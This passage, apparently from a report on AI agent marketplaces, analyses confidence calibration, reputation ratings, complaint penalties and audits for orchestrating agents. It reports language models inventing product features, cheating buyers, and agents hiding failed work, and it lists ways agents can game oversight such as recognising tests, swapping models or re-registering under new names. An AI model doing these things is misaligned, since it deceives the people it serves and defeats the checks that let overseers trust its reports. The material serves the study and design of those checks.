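An orchestrator with reliable grades can use them to adjust what agents state about their chances. Agora, which auctions parts of a question according to stated confidence, does this in two stages. It first applies a fixed correction learned from public benchmarks, with separate settings for different groups of similar tasks. If it can find out whether recent answers were right, it then makes a further adjustment:

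corrected confidence = σ(α × logit(p) + β)

In this formula, p is the confidence after the fixed correction, logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and σ turns the result back into a probability. With α at 0.5 and β at 0, 90% confidence becomes 75%, and 60% becomes 55%. The system changes α and β as results come in.

Zhou and colleagues, who developed Agora, compared its auction with using the better of the available models for everything. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

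| Benchmark | Auction without correction | Auction with correction |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | +0.5 | +3.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | −0.6 | +3.8 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | −1.3 | +8.7 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | −4.0 | +2.0 |

Without the correction, the auction did worse than a single model on four of the five benchmarks. It scored 49.3% on MathVision, compared with 50.0% for choosing a model at random, and it matched random choice on SciCode. On those two benchmarks, asking models how confident they were did not help until the orchestrator had learned how to interpret their answers.

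The strongest evidence for the correction comes from SPIQA, where the two models had different strengths. Grok found the right material 85% of the time and Qwen 67%, but Qwen gave high-quality answers more often. The auction sent most of the searching to Grok and about a third of the reasoning to Qwen. The benchmark already divides its questions into these steps, so the gain doesn't depend on how well Agora splits up a problem.

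The auction and the fixed correction account for only about 0.7 points of the 3.8-point gain on MMLU-Pro. Splitting the questions into steps raised the score from 68.1% to 70.0% before any auction took place. The auction and fixed correction then raised it to 70.7%, and it reached 71.9% only when the system was told which answers were correct. AIME has 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

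The correction produced only a tiny gain on SciCode. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the correction having been learned from competitive programming, which doesn't transfer well to scientific code. When tasks look unfamiliar, they suggest using the strongest agent, or moving a job to another agent only if that agent's bid is higher by a wide margin. None of these experiments gave the models a reason to exaggerate, so they don't show how well the correction would work against agents that learn to anticipate it.

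### Ratings in simulated markets

A market can also replace statements about competence with public ratings. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates this in AI-Work, a market resembling a freelancing site. Nobody, including the agent itself, can observe how skilled an agent is at each kind of task. In each round, an agent either bids a price for jobs or gives up the chance to earn to train instead.

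The platform keeps a separate rating for each kind of task. After a job with a quality score y between 0 and 1, it updates two running totals, r for good work and s for bad work:

r = λ × (old r) + y

s = λ × (old s) + (1 − y)

rating = (r + W × a) / (r + s + W)

Because λ is less than 1, old results count for less. A newcomer's starting rating is a, the average level in the market, and W determines how many results it takes to move the rating away from a. If a is 0.6, W is 1 and λ is 0.85, a newcomer starts at 0.60, rises to 0.80 after a perfect job and falls to 0.51 if it then fails completely.

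A higher λ makes the rating more precise but slower to reflect changes. For jobs that simply pass or fail, a λ of 0.85 makes the rating about as precise as a plain average of 12 jobs, which is too few to tell an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time. A λ of about 0.992 gives the precision of 250 jobs. But if the operator then replaces the model, the old model's work still carries half the weight after 87 jobs, compared with about four jobs at 0.85. A more precise rating therefore lets an operator benefit for longer from the old model's good record.

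An agent can also exploit the starting rating given to newcomers. In this example, an agent whose rating has fallen to 0.40 can return under a new name at 0.60. Chiu and colleagues leave manipulation of ratings out of their model, so their results don't show how much damage this would do.

In AI-Work, an agent that trains or fails to win a job takes a benchmark test, and the result updates its rating. This provides new evidence about agents even when they get no jobs, although somebody would have to pay for the tests on a real platform.

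A good rating doesn't guarantee work, because the platform also considers price. Under the standard settings, an agent rated 0.7 can match one rated 0.9 by asking a price about 31% lower. In a market with eight language models, GPT-5 had the second-lowest average rating but the second-largest share of the work.

Chiu and colleagues compared two ways of paying agents. Under flat pay, an agent receives its full price whatever the quality, and poor work hurts only its rating. Under performance-linked pay, it receives its price multiplied by the quality score, so an agent that asks for $80 and scores 0.5 gets $40. Clients benefited more from performance-linked pay in every version of the market, with their average benefit rising from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale. Agents also tended to train more, but that effect was weaker and less consistent.

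So paying for quality directly could still improve considerably on ratings alone. The effect may be a different size in real markets, because the main experiments used a formula to generate quality scores from hidden skill, and the platform always had access to the scores. A platform that can grade work that accurately can pay for results as well as record them.

Agents in this market benefited from judging themselves accurately. Instructions to consider the gap between their rating and their real competitiveness raised their average market share from 10.2% to 14.8%. If real markets work similarly, operators have a commercial reason to help their agents judge themselves accurately, though not necessarily to share those judgments with clients.

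### When the platform sees only complaints

Many platforms can't grade the work and have to rely on complaints. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that write product listings for a simulated shopping site. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, despite instructions to be honest. These were claims about products, but a developer writing an agent's skill description is in a similar position.

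The simulated platform never learns which claims are false. Only some misled buyers complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. A penalty proportional to all complaints would therefore hurt honest sellers. Suppose 6% of an honest seller's customers complain, each round's penalty is half the complaint rate, and a rating recovers a tenth of the distance to its maximum each round. The seller's rating would settle at 70%.

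Yang and colleagues instead use the formula

penalty = c × (1 + k × rating) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate and c sets the overall severity. Complaints below the margin τ cost the seller nothing. The platform sets τ slightly above the complaint rate of its least criticised sellers, which works as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

A higher k makes penalties harsher for highly rated sellers, because buyers examine their claims less carefully. In the simulation, τ was about 0.075 and k about 3.6. With complaints from 10% of buyers, a seller rated 0.9 would lose about 2.5 times as much as one rated 0.2. The platform can't learn the right k from complaints alone, because it doesn't know which buyers were misled. Yang and colleagues assume a rate at which scrutiny declines and leave estimating it from audits to future work.

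The margin that protects honest sellers also leaves some room for lying, especially by trusted sellers. Suppose half of the buyers misled by an unrated seller complain. With a k of 3.6, only about 11% of those misled by a seller with a perfect rating would complain. If 6% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, the unrated seller can mislead about 3% of its buyers before complaints reach the margin, and the top-rated seller can mislead about 31%. The harsher penalty makes no difference until complaints exceed the margin. Yang and colleagues report that their method withstands attempts to exploit the margin, but given these figures, a platform should probably still audit its most trusted sellers.

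The penalty protects buyers partly by reducing dishonest sellers' sales, even if those sellers don't change their behaviour. To encourage sellers to change, Yang and colleagues add a short note to a seller's prompt whenever its rating falls, asking it to reconsider anything that may have hurt its rating and sales. Sellers then invented far fewer features, while sellers whose ratings stayed high regardless kept inventing them. A comparison with a different note, added at the same moments, indicated that the extra prompt alone didn't explain the change. Describing the rating rule alone didn't produce the same kind of self-correction.

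This fits the earlier evidence that models often overlook an incentive until somebody points it out. The note goes into the seller's prompt, which limits what a platform can do alone. An outside operator that profits from false claims has little reason to add it.

Buyers can overlook incentives as well. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates markets in which GPT-5.1 agents sell expert services to other GPT-5.1 agents. Sellers can provide a cheap treatment that doesn't solve the buyer's problem and charge for an expensive one. Sellers that weren't instructed to care about buyers kept planning to cheat throughout the 16 rounds.

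Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects on honesty. Buyers' total earnings rose from $103 to $184 when sellers had no particular instructions, but fell from $160 to $55 when sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, because buyers kept returning to dishonest sellers with low prices. Making sellers legally responsible for solving the problem ensured that they solved it, although they still overcharged. Telling sellers to value fairness or the joint payoff also nearly eliminated the use of the cheap treatment for serious problems. A track record protects a buyer only if the buyer acts on it, so an orchestrator should probably have fixed rules for when to stop using an agent.

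### How the checks compare

An orchestrator can give an agent test tasks, consult its track record, audit a random sample of its jobs, or use a central router that chooses agents without asking them. These methods catch different problems.

| Check | What it catches | Main cost | How an agent or operator can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Inflated claims, before any real job is at risk | Writing, running and grading tasks for each kind of work | Recognise the test, or use a better model for it |
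| Track record | Persistent weakness on ordinary work | Many jobs, including failures that harm the principal | Choose easy jobs, change names, or replace the model |
| Random audits | Hidden failures and false accounts of finished work | Careful checking of each sampled job | Improve only what auditors look for |
| Central routing | Nothing directly, but it removes the reward for a high stated confidence | Building a router and collecting past results | Manipulate the records or descriptions that the router uses |

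Of these checks, only test tasks provide evidence about a new agent before it does real work. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman's rule for costly checks would reduce the expense by testing a challenger only when its claim is high enough. Old public test questions are a poor choice because the answers may be in the model's training data. Fresh tasks drawn from the orchestrator's own work are better, but the orchestrator can use each one only a limited number of times before the answers may leak.

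Random audits work well against frequent concealment. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its jobs and hides 62.5% of those failures, the average rate for the broken file reader. One job in eight then contains a hidden failure. If the orchestrator audits 10% of jobs, it will find the first hidden failure after 80 jobs on average. After 20 audits, or about 200 jobs, there is a 7% chance that it has found none.

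The same audits measure ability slowly. Collecting the 250 grades needed to tell an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 85% of the time would take 2,500 jobs. Audits also come after the work, so they can't prevent the first failures, and they may miss a rare disaster that falls outside the sample. If the orchestrator uses audits to reward honest reports, as in audited pivot scoring, it also has to check the agents it didn't select.

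Central routing avoids the problem of exaggerated confidence, but its results are mixed. In *MarketBench*, the central router's lead over the matching market was small enough to be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues compared Agora with three routers that choose a model based on the question itself. On MMLU-Pro, the routers scored 64.5%, 68.3% and 69.3%, while the stronger model alone scored 68.1%, so a router can do worse than always using the stronger model.

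A router also lacks information that only the agent has, such as whether it can access a database or has recently lost a tool. The orchestrator could ask agents about such facts and use the router to estimate their chances of success. A single request can check a claim of access, but checking a claimed 90% success rate takes many jobs.
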